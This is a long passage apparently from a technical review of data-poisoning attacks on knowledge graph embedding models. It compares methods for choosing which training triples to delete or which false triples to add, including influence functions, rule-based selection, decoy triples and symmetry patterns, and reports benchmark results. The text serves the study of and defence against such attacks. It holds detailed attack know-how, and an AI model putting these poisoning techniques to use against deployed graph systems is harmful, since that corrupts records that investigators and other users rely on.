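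Gradient similarity compares how the two triples would affect training. The gradient g(x) of the loss for a triple x determines how a training step on x would move every vector in the model. If the gradients of the target and the candidate point in similar directions, training on the candidate has probably raised the target's score too, so deleting the candidate should lower that score. The comparison uses the same three measures.

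Influence functions add the curvature of the loss. For a target t and a candidate x, the influence score is

g(t) · H⁻¹ g(x)

where H now covers all the vectors in the model, and not just one entity's as in CRIAGE. The sign can cause confusion. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the general result that raising the weight of x in the loss by a small ε shifts the model's parameters by −ε H⁻¹ g(x). Removing x lowers its weight, so the minus sign disappears. A positive influence score therefore means that the target's loss rises when x goes, and that x was supporting the target.

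H⁻¹ is too large to calculate for a model of realistic size. A DistMult model with 200 dimensions has about 2.9 million parameters on FB15k-237, so H would have almost nine trillion entries. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead estimate the product H⁻¹ g(t) once per target from samples of the training data, then score each candidate with a single dot product. They also add a damping term to H because an embedding model's loss can curve downwards in some directions, and H may then have no inverse.

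Influence functions are still slow. Choosing deletions for 100 DistMult targets on FB15k-237 took 79 minutes with influence functions, compared with 109 seconds with the dot product of gradients and 0.15 seconds with cosine similarity. Despite the extra time, deletions chosen with influence functions did about as much damage as those chosen with gradients alone.

That seems to conflict with the test on Nations, where leaving out the curvature ruined the estimate. But that test compared the ranking of all the candidates, while an attacker who can make only one edit needs only the top candidate to be right. The graphs and training procedures also differed.

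*Efficient Knowledge Graph Unlearning with Zeroth-order Information* (2025) uses influence functions outside attacks, to remove a triple's effect from a trained model without retraining it. The method estimates how deleting the triple would shift the vectors, as an attacker would, and then applies that shift as a correction. To save time, it updates only entities and relations within a few steps of the deleted triple.

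Gradient Rollback, which Lawrence and colleagues published in 2021, records the updates that each triple causes during training. To estimate the effect of deleting a triple, it subtracts that triple's updates from the final vectors and recalculates the target's score. In experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, it did no better than random deletion. That result may be unreliable, because Gradient Rollback's developers later pointed to possible mistakes in how the published attack code implements the method.

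### Finding the supporting triple with rules

These methods all need the model's learned vectors, and some also need its loss function. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, use only the training triples. They assume that an embedding model learns regularities in the graph, many of which simple rules can also express, so the triple that the best rule depends on should also matter to the embedding.

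A program called AnyBURL learns the rules. Each rule has a confidence, which is the number of correct predictions it makes divided by the number of all its predictions. Betz and colleagues restrict the program to three short patterns, because earlier work suggested that embeddings do not represent longer chains well. In the examples below, the arrow means "follows from":

| Pattern | Example | Confidence |
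|---|---|---|
| One triple between the same two entities | related_form(X, Y) ← related_form(Y, X) | 0.92 |
| A chain of two triples | nationality(X, Y) ← born(X, Z), located(Z, Y) | 0.76 |
| One triple with fixed entities | nutrient(Cheese, X) ← nutrient(Milk, X) | 0.86 |

To attack a target, the method finds all the rules that predict it from training triples and keeps the one with the highest confidence. For the target (Sawashiro, nationality, Japan), which is about the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro, this is the rule about places of birth. The rule predicts the target from two triples, (Sawashiro, born, Tokyo) and (Tokyo, located, Japan), and the method deletes one of them at random. Learning the rules takes 100 seconds per graph, and each attack then takes about 0.05 seconds.

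The method can also leave the original triple in the graph and add a corrupted copy, in which a random entity replaces the one that is not part of the target. The new entity must not already appear in that position of the relation anywhere in the graph. The copy of Sawashiro's birth triple could be (Sawashiro, born, Cheese), but not (Sawashiro, born, Paris) if anyone in the graph was born in Paris. Betz and colleagues call the result a "senseless statement" about one of the target's entities. They choose the new entity by drawing a random triple and taking one of its ends, so well-connected entities, which are harder to move, come up more often, and this may help the attack.

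The method considers only the best rule, so it can miss how much other evidence there is. When Betz and colleagues deleted one supporting triple after another, they found that the graph also records that Sawashiro is a Japanese voice actor and lives in Tokyo. Rules can derive her nationality from both facts, so a single deletion probably won't be enough.

Shi, Sun and Tong (2024), in *eXpath*, try to take all of this support into account. They collect the chains of up to three triples that link the target's subject to its object, turn the reliable ones into rules, and score each candidate by the number and confidence of the rules it belongs to. For Sawashiro, this would favour (Tokyo, located, Japan), since the rules about birth and residence both use it. Deleting that triple may not do more damage, though, because Tokyo and Japan are likely to occur in many other triples that hold their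 vectors in place, whereas a voice actor occurs in fewer. Rule support measures how much of the evidence depends on a triple, but it doesn't measure how far the vectors will move without it. Counting rule support can also guide deletions across a whole graph.

### Why a good deletion is also an explanation

Someone who wants to know why a model made a prediction can ask which training triples it could not have done without. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, call these triples a necessary explanation. They define it as the smallest set X of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, worsens the prediction's rank the most. There are two goals, to keep the number of triples |X| small and to make the change in rank large:

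Ψ = rank after retraining − rank before

Removing few triples and lowering the prediction's rank as far as possible can conflict. If removing one triple moves a prediction from rank 1 to rank 16, and removing two moves it to rank 31, the first explanation is smaller but the second has a larger effect. Fixing the number of removed triples, |X|, at 1 resolves the conflict and leaves the same problem that an attacker faces when limited to one deletion. Lonardi and colleagues therefore list CRIAGE and the methods of Zhang, Bhardwaj and Betz as explanation methods that differ in how they estimate the effect Ψ and in which triples they consider.

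Rossi and colleagues published Kelpie in 2022 as an explanation method, but an attacker could also use it. Kelpie comes closer to real retraining than the attack methods do. It first narrows the candidates to the 10 to 30 triples about the target's subject that lead to the object by the shortest paths. It then removes a candidate and retrains only the vectors of the entities and relations in the subject's triples, keeping the rest frozen. If no single triple has enough effect, it tries sets of up to four.

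The two purposes diverge when several triples independently support a prediction. Sawashiro's birth in Tokyo is a good reason to think she is Japanese, and most people would accept it as an explanation. But if the model still predicts her nationality without that triple, an attack that deletes it fails. A weak attack can therefore mean either that the method picked the wrong triple or that no single triple was decisive.

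### Whether the chosen triples matter after retraining

Lonardi and colleagues ran the usual delete-and-retrain test on several of these methods, with 50 predictions that a ComplEx model ranked first on FB15k-237:

| Method | Triples deleted per target | Targets still at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 on average | 72% |
| Kelpie, limited to one triple | 1 | 78% |
| Direct deletion (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | 80% |
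| Rules (Betz and colleagues) | 1 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 96% |

Most predictions survived under every method, even when almost four triples were deleted. With 50 targets, each one counts for two percentage points, so the top three methods that delete one triple are only a few targets apart. The comparison also lacks a baseline for retraining without deletions. Betz and colleagues ran one for ComplEx on the same graph, and only 77% of their targets kept rank 1 after retraining on the unchanged data. The training settings differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they give no reason to think that deleting the single triples selected in the 2025 test had any effect.

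On WN18RR, by contrast, ComplEx still ranked 97% of the targets first after plain retraining, but only 20% after the rule-based deletions. So the method does find decisive triples where they exist, although many of these targets depend on a single reversed triple.

*Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) helps to explain the losses from plain retraining. The researchers trained seven kinds of model five times each, changing only the random seeds. ComplEx's overall MRR on FB15k-237 varied by about 0.001. Yet for most combinations of model and graph, two runs gave the same top answer to about 60% of the test questions or fewer. TransE was steadier, at 80% or more. These figures cover all test questions, including many that the models answer badly, so targets that start at rank 1 are probably more stable. The experiment involved no deletions, but it means that a change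 in rank after a single retraining is weak evidence that the deleted triple caused it. A sound test would retrain several times with the triple and several times without it, and compare the averages.

Two DistMult runs on FB15k-237 agreed on average on only 5.6 of an entity's 10 nearest neighbours, so a method that measures similarity between learned vectors could also select different triples depending on the seed. Méroué and colleagues did not test this. The rule-based method avoids this problem because it does not use the vectors, but it chooses randomly between the triples of a chain, so its selection still depends partly on chance.

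## How false triples are built and what limits the choice

An attacker who adds triples can combine any entity with any relation, whereas deletion offers only a short list of candidates. In practice, an attacker can't retrain the model to test each of millions of combinations, and the usual ranking procedure excludes any wrong answer that the attacker inserts directly. Many of the remaining combinations are absurd enough that a reader of the graph would notice them.

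### Millions of candidates for one target

In CRIAGE, the false triple must share the target's object, but the attacker can choose any subject and any relation. The number of candidates is therefore the number of entities times the number of relations. For YAGO3-10, that is 123,170 × 37, or about 4.56 million. A deletion under the same restriction has about nine candidates on average, because the average entity in YAGO3-10 is the object of about nine training triples.

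| Graph | Possible additions with a fixed object | Possible deletions with a fixed object, on average |
|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 0.45 million | 2 |
| FB15k-237 | 3.4 million | 19 |
| YAGO3-10 | 4.6 million | 9 |
| FB15k | 20.1 million | 32 |

Allowing triples that share the target's subject doubles the numbers in both columns. If the attack needs two false triples that work together, the number of combinations is roughly the square of the number in the table.

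Zhang and colleagues score additions with their deletion formula turned round. With δ as the shift that would hurt the target most, the benefit of adding (s, rⱼ, oⱼ) is

benefit = λ₂ f(s + δ, rⱼ, oⱼ) − λ₃ f(s, rⱼ, oⱼ)

A good addition fits the subject better after the shift than before it. In the earlier TransE example, s is at (0, 0) and δ is (−1, 0). When both weights are 1, a false triple that would fit perfectly with s at (−1, 0) scores −1 before the shift and 0 after it, so its benefit is 1. One that would fit perfectly with s at (−6, 0) scores −6 before and −5 after, so its benefit is also 1. With equal weights, every candidate in the right direction ties for the highest benefit, however far away it is, and there may be many such ties among millions of candidates.

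Scoring every candidate takes too long, so Zhang and colleagues score a random sample. Even with sampling, choosing the additions for one target took 3.36 seconds on a laptop, compared with 0.13 seconds for deletions. For indirect attacks, additions took 14.04 seconds and deletions took 1.22 seconds.

Sampling could miss the best candidates. In their study of influence scores, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that these additions did little more damage than random ones, and they attributed this to the sampling. The same team's results in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) give some reason to doubt that explanation. The team ran the attack with a large and a small sample, usually 20% and 5% of the candidates. Across four models and two graphs, the larger sample gave the stronger attack three times and the smaller one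 twice, and they tied three times. The resulting MRRs never differed by more than 0.03. A 5% sample should contain about five of the 100 best candidates, so it would rarely miss all of them. The benefit score is probably a weaker part of the method than the sampling.

### Searching among vectors

CRIAGE avoids the long list by searching for a vector first. Its formula estimates the effect of a false triple from z′, the combined vector of the triple's subject and relation. The formula works for any z′, including one that no real pair produces, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues start from some z′ and adjust it step by step to increase the estimated damage.

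The attacker then has to turn the resulting vector into a subject and a relation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues train a second network for this. Its first half is fixed and calculates z′ from a subject and a relation, as the embedding model does. Its second half, the decoder, learns to recover the two inputs from z′. For DistMult, the decoder has one linear layer followed by two separate ones, which pick the subject and the relation. For ConvE, the decoder starts with a layer that reverses the convolution.

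| Share of test pairs that the decoder recovered | DistMult | ConvE |
|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 89.5% | 94.2% |
| YAGO3-10 | 96.4% | 98.0% |

These figures are high, but every vector in the test came from a real pair. The search usually produces a vector that matches no real pair, so there is no correct answer to recover. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the estimated damage remains after the vector is converted to a real pair. DistMult doesn't strictly need a decoder. Pezeshkpour and colleagues mention that a standard search for the real pair with the largest dot product would also work, but they wanted one method for several models.

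A simpler attack skips the optimisation, reverses the sign of the target's combined vector z and passes −z to the decoder. With the whole YAGO3-10 test set as targets, this lowered DistMult's Hits@1 from 37.0% to 33.2%. Random additions lowered it to 34.9% and CRIAGE's to 29.1%, so CRIAGE's optimisation produced more damaging triples than reversing the sign alone. CRIAGE's advantage over random additions did not carry over to WN18RR, where Bhardwaj and colleagues later measured an MRR of 0.98 after CRIAGE's additions and 0.99 after random ones.

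### Replacing one entity of an influential triple

Bhardwaj and colleagues reuse the influence scores from their deletion attack to find the most influential triple in the target's neighbourhood. They leave that triple in the graph and add a copy, replacing the entity that is not part of the target with the entity least similar to it. They measure similarity by cosine for the multiplicative models and by distance for TransE. This takes one comparison per entity, about 14,500 on FB15k-237, instead of one per combination of entity and relation.

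A false triple that copies an original triple but replaces its object is expected to reduce the original's influence. In DistMult, the gradient for a triple (s, r, o) pulls the subject's vector towards r ∘ o, so a replacement whose vector points in the opposite direction from o's pulls the subject's vector the opposite way.

In the fraud example, the influential triple is (Joe, holds, Account_7), with Joe = (1, 1, 1), holds = (1, 1, 2) and Account_7 = (2, 1, 1). It pulls Joe towards (2, 1, 2). Suppose Account_9 is (−1, −1, 0), which has a cosine of −0.87 with Account_7. The false triple (Joe, holds, Account_9) pulls Joe towards (−1, −1, 0). The target's score is the dot product of Joe's vector with (2, 2, 1), so one unit of the original pull raises the score by 8, and one unit of the false pull lowers it by 4. But the false pull is much stronger at first, because the model gives the false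 triple a score of −2 and a probability of 0.12, so its strength is 0.88, while the original triple has a probability of 0.99 and hardly pulls at all.

The attack may still fail because Account_9 occurs in only one other recorded triple, so training can move its vector instead of Joe's. Choosing the least similar entity does not ensure that the entity is well connected.

On WN18RR, the best of these additions lowered the MRR of the three multiplicative models to between 0.86 and 0.89, while random additions left it at 0.97 to 0.99. On FB15k-237, the best additions lowered MRR by only 0.02 to 0.04 more than random ones did. Each figure for the best additions comes from the most effective of seven ways of measuring influence, so some of the small margin on FB15k-237 may be luck.

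### Why inserting the wrong answer does not work

Filtered ranking leaves out any other answer that already forms a triple in the training data. An attacker who wants (Sam, allied_with, Joe) to rank lower therefore can't rely on inserting (Sam, allied_with, Ann) to move Ann above Joe. Training would raise Ann's score, but she would no longer be in the list. If she had ranked above Joe before the attack, removing her would improve his rank.

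Bhardwaj and colleagues confirm in their attack rules that filtering prevents the attacker from adding the competing triple itself, although adding it would be the obvious way to raise its rank.

The restriction comes from the test procedure and may not apply to a system in use. An investigator who looks up Sam's allies would probably see both recorded and predicted allies, including the false entry for Ann. Benchmark results may therefore understate what an attacker can do by adding a triple, although in this case the damage comes from a false record rather than a false prediction.

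Filtering can also help deletions lower the target's rank. Suppose the target is (James Cameron, directed, Titanic) and the attacker deletes (James Cameron, directed, Avatar). If the researchers build the filter from the edited graph, *Avatar* is no longer a recorded answer and returns to the ranking as a competitor, a very plausible one because it is true. The target could lose first place even if its own score hasn't changed. This wouldn't happen if the filter came from the original graph, so comparisons of deletions and additions should state which graph they used for filtering.

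### Raising a decoy

The attacker can avoid the filter by adding triples that make a wrong answer look more plausible, without adding the wrong answer itself. This wrong answer, such as (Sam, allied_with, Ann), is called a decoy triple.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried an early version of this in 2019. They took the false triple that the model ranked second, behind the target, and used CRIAGE to find an addition that would raise its score. This reduced Hits@1 more than lowering the target's score did in all eight comparisons, which covered two models, two graphs and two sets of targets. One set contained 100 correct predictions that scored only slightly higher than the next candidate. For DistMult on YAGO3-10, Hits@1 on these targets fell from 100% to 58.0% when CRIAGE lowered the target's score, and to 50.5% when it raised the false triple's score. Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain that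 a false triple's score is easier to change because the triple has no existing evidence behind it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues developed the idea further with patterns that embedding models learn from the graph. If a relation is symmetric, for example, a model that has seen a triple will also predict its reverse. The attacker picks a pattern that would imply the decoy and inserts the triples that the pattern needs. For the decoy (Sam, allied_with, Ann), the possibilities include:

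| Pattern | Rule | Triples to insert |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | allied_with(X, Y) ← allied_with(Y, X) | (Ann, allied_with, Sam) |
| Inversion | allied_with(X, Y) ← has_ally(Y, X) | (Ann, has_ally, Sam) |
| Composition | allied_with(X, Y) ← holds(X, Z), held_by(Z, Y) | (Sam, holds, Account_9), (Account_9, held_by, Ann) |

Symmetry suits DistMult particularly well because DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score. Let Sam be (2, 1, −1), allied_with (1, 2, −1) and Ann (0, 1, −1). The target (Sam, allied_with, Joe) scores 5 and the decoy (Sam, allied_with, Ann) scores 1. Inserting (Ann, allied_with, Sam) pulls Ann's vector in the direction (2, 2, 1). If her vector moves by half of that, to (1, 2, −0.5), the inserted triple and the decoy both score 5.5. Ann now outranks Joe, and the filter doesn't remove her because only the reversed triple is in the data.

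Joe's score doesn't change in this example. An obscure entity whose vector moves easily weakens the other attacks, but here the attacker wants Ann's vector to move. The attack still meets some resistance, because training may treat the decoy itself as a false example.

### Choosing the relations and entities

The symmetry attack uses the target's own relation, so the attacker only has to choose the decoy. Inversion also requires a suitable relation and composition requires two. Bhardwaj and colleagues choose them by arithmetic on the relation vectors. For multiplicative models, they assume that the subject's vector times the relation's is close to the object's, component by component. If r′ is the inverse of r, applying both should lead back to the start:

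r ∘ r′ ≈ (1, …, 1)

Relations r₁ and r₂ compose to r if r₁ ∘ r₂ ≈ r. In TransE, this condition becomes r₁ + r₂ ≈ r, and the condition for r and r′ to be inverses becomes r + r′ ≈ 0. For example, if born_in is (1, 2) and located_in is (3, 0), they compose to (4, 2). The attacker looks for the pair whose sum is closest to the target's relation. FB15k-237 has 56,169 ordered pairs of relations, but the attacker needs to calculate their compositions only once for all targets.

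Bhardwaj and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the decoy. One takes the false triple that the model ranks just below the target. Another takes the entity whose vector is least similar to the target entity's, by cosine. The third uses a soft truth score, which measures how well a case satisfies a rule. If the model gives the rule's conditions a probability a and the decoy a probability b, the score is

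1 − a(1 − b)

The score is low when the model gives the conditions a high probability and the decoy a low one. The attacker picks the decoy with the lowest score, the one for which the model's predictions most contradict the rule. With DistMult and the symmetry rule, a and b are always equal. The score then reaches its minimum of 0.75 when both are 0.5, so the method picks the decoy whose probability is closest to 0.5.

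For composition, the attacker must also choose a middle entity, such as Account_9. Checking every combination of decoy and middle entity on FB15k-237 would take about 210 million checks per target. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore group the possible middle entities into clusters, use the clusters to choose a decoy, and then choose the middle entity.

Most versions are fast. Choosing the additions for all the targets on WN18 took 20 to 35 seconds with symmetry, compared with 82 to 667 seconds for the sampling attack of Zhang and colleagues. Only composition with soft truth scores was slow, taking 8 to 101 minutes.

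### How well each pattern works

The targets were all the test triples that the original model ranked in the top ten, so their MRR started below 1. Each target had two decoys, one for the subject and one for the object. Symmetry and inversion add one triple per decoy, and composition adds two. The table gives the lowest MRR that any of the three ways of choosing a decoy achieved on WN18RR:

| MRR on targets, WN18RR | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
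|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Random additions near the target | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Symmetry | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Inversion | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Composition | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Symmetry was by far the strongest pattern against the multiplicative models. It reduced performance much more than replacing an entity did, but the attack also inserted more triples. DistMult had 1,315 targets, so the symmetry attack inserted up to 2,630 triples at once, or 3% of the training data, while the entity-replacement experiments inserted no more than 100. Some of the damage to a target may therefore come from triples meant for other targets.

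Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the result to the symmetric scoring functions of DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, but only DistMult's is strictly symmetric. ComplEx can give a triple and its reverse opposite scores, as the earlier example with imaginary numbers showed. For ComplEx and ConvE, a likelier reason is that WN18RR contains many symmetric relations, from which both models can learn symmetry. On FB15k-237, symmetry-based additions lowered the MRR of both models only to 0.51, against 0.54 for ComplEx and 0.56 for ConvE with random additions. DistMult's MRR fell from 0.61 to 0.46, the largest drop of the four models.

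In TransE, the symmetry attack doesn't raise the decoy's score in the same way. Fitting (Ann, allied_with, Sam) places Ann one relation vector before Sam, but she would have to be one relation vector after him for the decoy to score well. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the attack works by moving Sam instead, which would make it a direct attack on the target's vector. On WN18RR, it did only slightly more damage than random additions.

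The inversion attack had few inverse relations to exploit on either benchmark, because both were built to exclude them. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the older WN18, which keeps them. Inversion became the best attack on ComplEx, lowering its Hits@1 from 99% to 68%. Against DistMult it was still no better than random additions (an MRR of 0.79 compared with 0.80), while symmetry lowered the MRR to 0.50. This is odd because DistMult can represent two inverse relations with the same vector, in which case adding a triple with the true inverse should raise the decoy as much as symmetry does. The attack's arithmetic probably selected the wrong relations.

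The composition attack improved TransE's predictions on WN18RR. Bhardwaj and colleagues think that TransE is sensitive to composition patterns and benefits from adding them to a graph that lacks them. They found that the decoys' ranks had improved as well. But sensitivity to composition doesn't explain why, in their own results, the symmetry attack with soft truth scores also raised TransE's MRR, from 0.36 to 0.57.

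### Types and plausibility

A relation normally accepts only certain types of entity. Its signature states which ones, so "was born in" takes a person as subject and a place as object. CRIAGE does not check signatures, and its additions often violate them. Pezeshkpour and colleagues list examples from YAGO3-10:

| Target | Addition chosen by CRIAGE |
|---|---|
| (Princess Henriette, hasChild, Violante Bavaria) | (Al Jazira Club, playsFor, Violante Bavaria) |
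| (Quincy Promes, wasBornIn, Amsterdam) | (Gmina Krzeszyce, hasGender, Amsterdam) |
| (Brisbane Airport, isConnectedTo, Boulia Airport) | (Victoria Wood, wasBornIn, Boulia Airport) |

The first addition puts a princess in the role of a football team, and the second puts a city in the role of a gender. The third is less absurd because an airport is a place. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observe that most of the additions are attempts to change the type of the target's object.

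This follows from CRIAGE's formula, which favours triples that the model finds implausible and whose combined vector points away from the target's. A subject and relation that normally take a different type of object tend to meet both conditions. The entity-replacement attack has the same tendency, because the entity least similar to a bank account may well not be an account. The rule-based method of Betz and colleagues goes further and uses only entities that never occur in that position.

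Requiring correct types would shorten the search. Violante Bavaria is a person, so only relations such as hasChild, isMarriedTo, influences and hasAdvisor can have her as their object. But a triple can have correct types and still be implausible, such as (Victoria Wood, hasChild, Violante Bavaria), which makes a modern comedian the mother of a seventeenth-century princess.

The requirement would also weaken a direct attack, at least by CRIAGE's estimate. In the earlier worked example, a false triple with a probability of 0.05 and an alignment of −0.8 changed the target's score by −1.39. Suppose that the best triple with correct types has a probability of 0.5 and an alignment of −0.2. The change is then

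0.5 × (−0.2) / (0.5 + 0.25) ≈ −0.13

or about a tenth as much. The numbers are invented, but any triple that the model already finds plausible exerts less pull.

Requiring plausible triples may weaken decoy attacks much less. The triple (Ann, allied_with, Sam) has the right types, and the attack works because the model learns to score it highly. The results of Bhardwaj and colleagues allow a rough check, because some of their decoys ranked just below the target, and so were plausible by the model's own scores, while others were chosen for their dissimilarity and often won't be. When the attack used symmetry, the dissimilar decoys did more damage in five of the eight combinations of model and graph, and the plausible ones in three. Averaged over the four models, the plausible decoys did slightly more damage on WN18RR, leaving an MRR of 0.51 against 0.53, and slightly less on FB15k-237, leaving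 0.54 against 0.51. This evidence is indirect, because Bhardwaj and colleagues did not check the decoys' types, and a person would not always find a highly ranked entity plausible.

Some attackers may accept a weaker effect in return for a lower risk of discovery. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention an attack, published by Banerjee and colleagues in 2021, that aims to reduce this risk instead of maximising the damage.

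### Negative rules

Zhao and colleagues want their false triples to be as implausible as possible, but their method still has to take some account of types. They have no specific target, so they try to make the model learn bad rules about the whole graph. A program called NCRL first learns rules and gives each a confidence. For every relation, the attacker keeps the rules with the lowest confidence and makes them worse by replacing one of the relations in their conditions, which produces what are called negative rules.

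Take the rule

bornIn(X, Y) ← bornIn(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)

which says that a person born in a city was also born in the country where the city lies. Replacing locatedIn with hasJob gives a rule that never applies, because Z would have to be both a birthplace and a person with a job. Such a rule produces no triples to insert. Replacing the first bornIn with studyIn gives a rule that does apply:

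bornIn(X, Y) ← studyIn(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)

The new rule takes the city where a person studied, finds the country that city is in, and gives that country as the person's birthplace. This produces false triples such as (James Cameron, bornIn, USA).

To find replacements that fit, Zhao and colleagues measure how often two relations occur with the same entities:

cor(r → rᵢ) = (number of entities with both r and rᵢ) / (number of entities with r)

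If 1,000 entities occur with bornIn and 400 of them also occur with studyIn, the correlation is 0.4. A relation that shares only 10 entities with bornIn has a correlation of 0.01. The method uses the replacement with the highest correlation, then searches the graph for every case that meets the new rule's conditions. The rule's conclusion in each case becomes a candidate for insertion.

This makes the conditions of the rule fit together, but it doesn't check the conclusion. The triple about Cameron happens to have the right types, but a low-confidence rule could have a conclusion unrelated to its conditions, and the inserted triples would then be nonsense. In other cases the conclusion may be true, since many people study in the country where they were born. A true triple is unlikely to do the damage the attacker wants.

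## Experiments that attack single predictions

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test both deletion and addition on the same targets, in 2019, followed by Bhardwaj and colleagues in 2021 and Betz and colleagues in 2022. Deletion did more damage than addition in nearly every comparison, by a wide margin on the WordNet graphs and a narrow one on the Freebase graphs. How far these margins can be trusted depends on how many edits each method was allowed, how much damage random edits did, and which predictions were targeted.

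### One deletion against six additions

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 targets at random from each graph's test set, regardless of how the model ranked them. They allowed one deletion or six additions per target on WN18, and four deletions or eight additions on FB15k. They attacked TransE, TransR and RESCAL. TransR projects the entities into a relation-specific space and then adds the relation's vector, as TransE does. RESCAL gives each relation a full matrix, while DistMult keeps only the diagonal.

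| MRR on targets | Original | Random deletions | Chosen deletions | Random additions | Chosen additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18, TransE | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

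Deletion was more effective than addition in all six rows, with fewer edits. On WN18, one chosen deletion lowered MRR by 0.25 to 0.38 more than a random deletion did, while six chosen additions lowered it by 0.09 to 0.19 more than six random ones. For TransE on WN18, random additions had half the effect of chosen ones. On FB15k, chosen deletions lowered MRR by 0.06 to 0.07 more than random deletions, and chosen additions lowered it by 0.00 to 0.03 more than random additions.

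Zhang and colleagues varied the budget for TransE on WN18 and found that each further edit did less than the one before, because the attacker uses up the best candidates first. Dividing the effects above by the number of edits therefore doesn't show that one deletion is worth a dozen or more additions. But the unequal budgets favour addition, so equal budgets would probably have widened the gap between deletion and addition.

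The WN18 rows need more caution because that graph contains reversed triples. One deletion per target cut RESCAL's Hits@10 from 0.72 to 0.05. The obvious explanation is that the attack usually deleted the target's own reverse, but this would require the code to use a wider definition of a candidate than the published one. The published definition requires a candidate to have the same subject as the target, and a reversed triple has that subject as its object. If the code followed the published definition, these predictions depended on a single fact for some other reason.

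### One edit of each kind

Bhardwaj and colleagues gave deletion and addition attacks the same budget of one edit per target. They used 100 targets that the original model ranked first, except for TransE on WN18RR, which had only 15. The table shows the lowest MRR that any attack in their comparison reached, alongside the MRR after a random edit in the target's neighbourhood. The MRR before any edit was 1.00.

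| MRR on targets | Best deletion | Random deletion | Best addition | Random addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
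| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

For the three multiplicative models on WN18RR, deleting a random triple near the target did slightly more damage than the best addition found by any method. A target in WN18RR has only eight or nine neighbouring triples on average, so a random pick hits the decisive one fairly often. For DistMult, random deletions from anywhere in the graph left MRR at 0.97, and the best deletions lowered it by a further 0.72. If one in every eight or nine random picks near the target did that much damage and the rest did none, MRR would be about 0.88, close to the measured 0.87.

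The table reports the best result from nine or ten attacks, so it makes both kinds of edit look more effective than they typically are. CRIAGE allows a cleaner comparison because it selects deletions and additions with the same formula. For DistMult on WN18RR, its deletions left MRR at 0.73 and its additions left it at 0.98, although the formula predicts a larger effect for additions. On FB15k-237, MRR was 0.62 after deletions and 0.66 after additions, and random additions worked as well as CRIAGE's.

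Deletion remains strong on WN18RR with a different loss function. When Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained DistMult with the loss that CRIAGE assumes, which evaluates each candidate answer separately, the best deletions lowered MRR to 0.12. They did not repeat the additions with that loss.

### Why the gap nearly closes on the denser graph

On FB15k-237, DistMult's MRR was 0.10 lower after the best deletions than after random deletions, and 0.04 lower after the best additions than after random additions. On WN18RR, the differences were 0.62 and 0.10. Deletion still had more than twice the effect of addition on FB15k-237, but both effects were smaller than on WN18RR. For ComplEx, the ratio between the two effects depends on the baseline. The best additions lowered MRR by 0.06 more than random additions near the target, but by only 0.03 more than random additions anywhere in the graph.

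Bhardwaj and colleagues attributed the difference between the graphs to density, since more triples support each prediction in FB15k-237. They counted the neighbours of their targets and found far fewer in WN18RR. They compared medians, because the counts in FB15k-237 vary so much that a few hubs would distort the mean.

A crude model shows why density should weaken deletion attacks more than addition attacks. Suppose a target keeps its rank as long as at least one of k supporting triples remains in the graph. A single deletion destroys the prediction when k = 1 but changes nothing when k = 3. An addition leaves all the supporting triples in place, so it can only work by shifting the embedding vectors. Density weakens that effect too, but it also prevents a single deletion from removing all of the target's support.

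Redundant support also makes the right deletions harder to find. If any one of three triples is enough to support a prediction, each will get a low influence score, even though deleting all three would overturn the prediction. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention research on the influence of groups of training examples as a possible approach, but did not test it on knowledge graphs.

Larger budgets have not helped much so far. Zhang and colleagues deleted four triples per target on FB15k, which lowered MRR by only 0.06 or 0.07. Kelpie's sets, averaging almost four triples, left most predictions on FB15k-237 at rank 1. Neither experiment shows what effect an optimal set of four would have.

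### Additions against TransE on WN18RR

In the 2021 results for TransE on WN18RR, no method of choosing additions did more damage than random additions in the neighbourhood. The random additions left the MRR at 0.76, compared with 0.77 for influence functions and 0.87 for cosine similarity. But cosine similarity found some of the best deletions for the same model, which left the MRR at 0.56.

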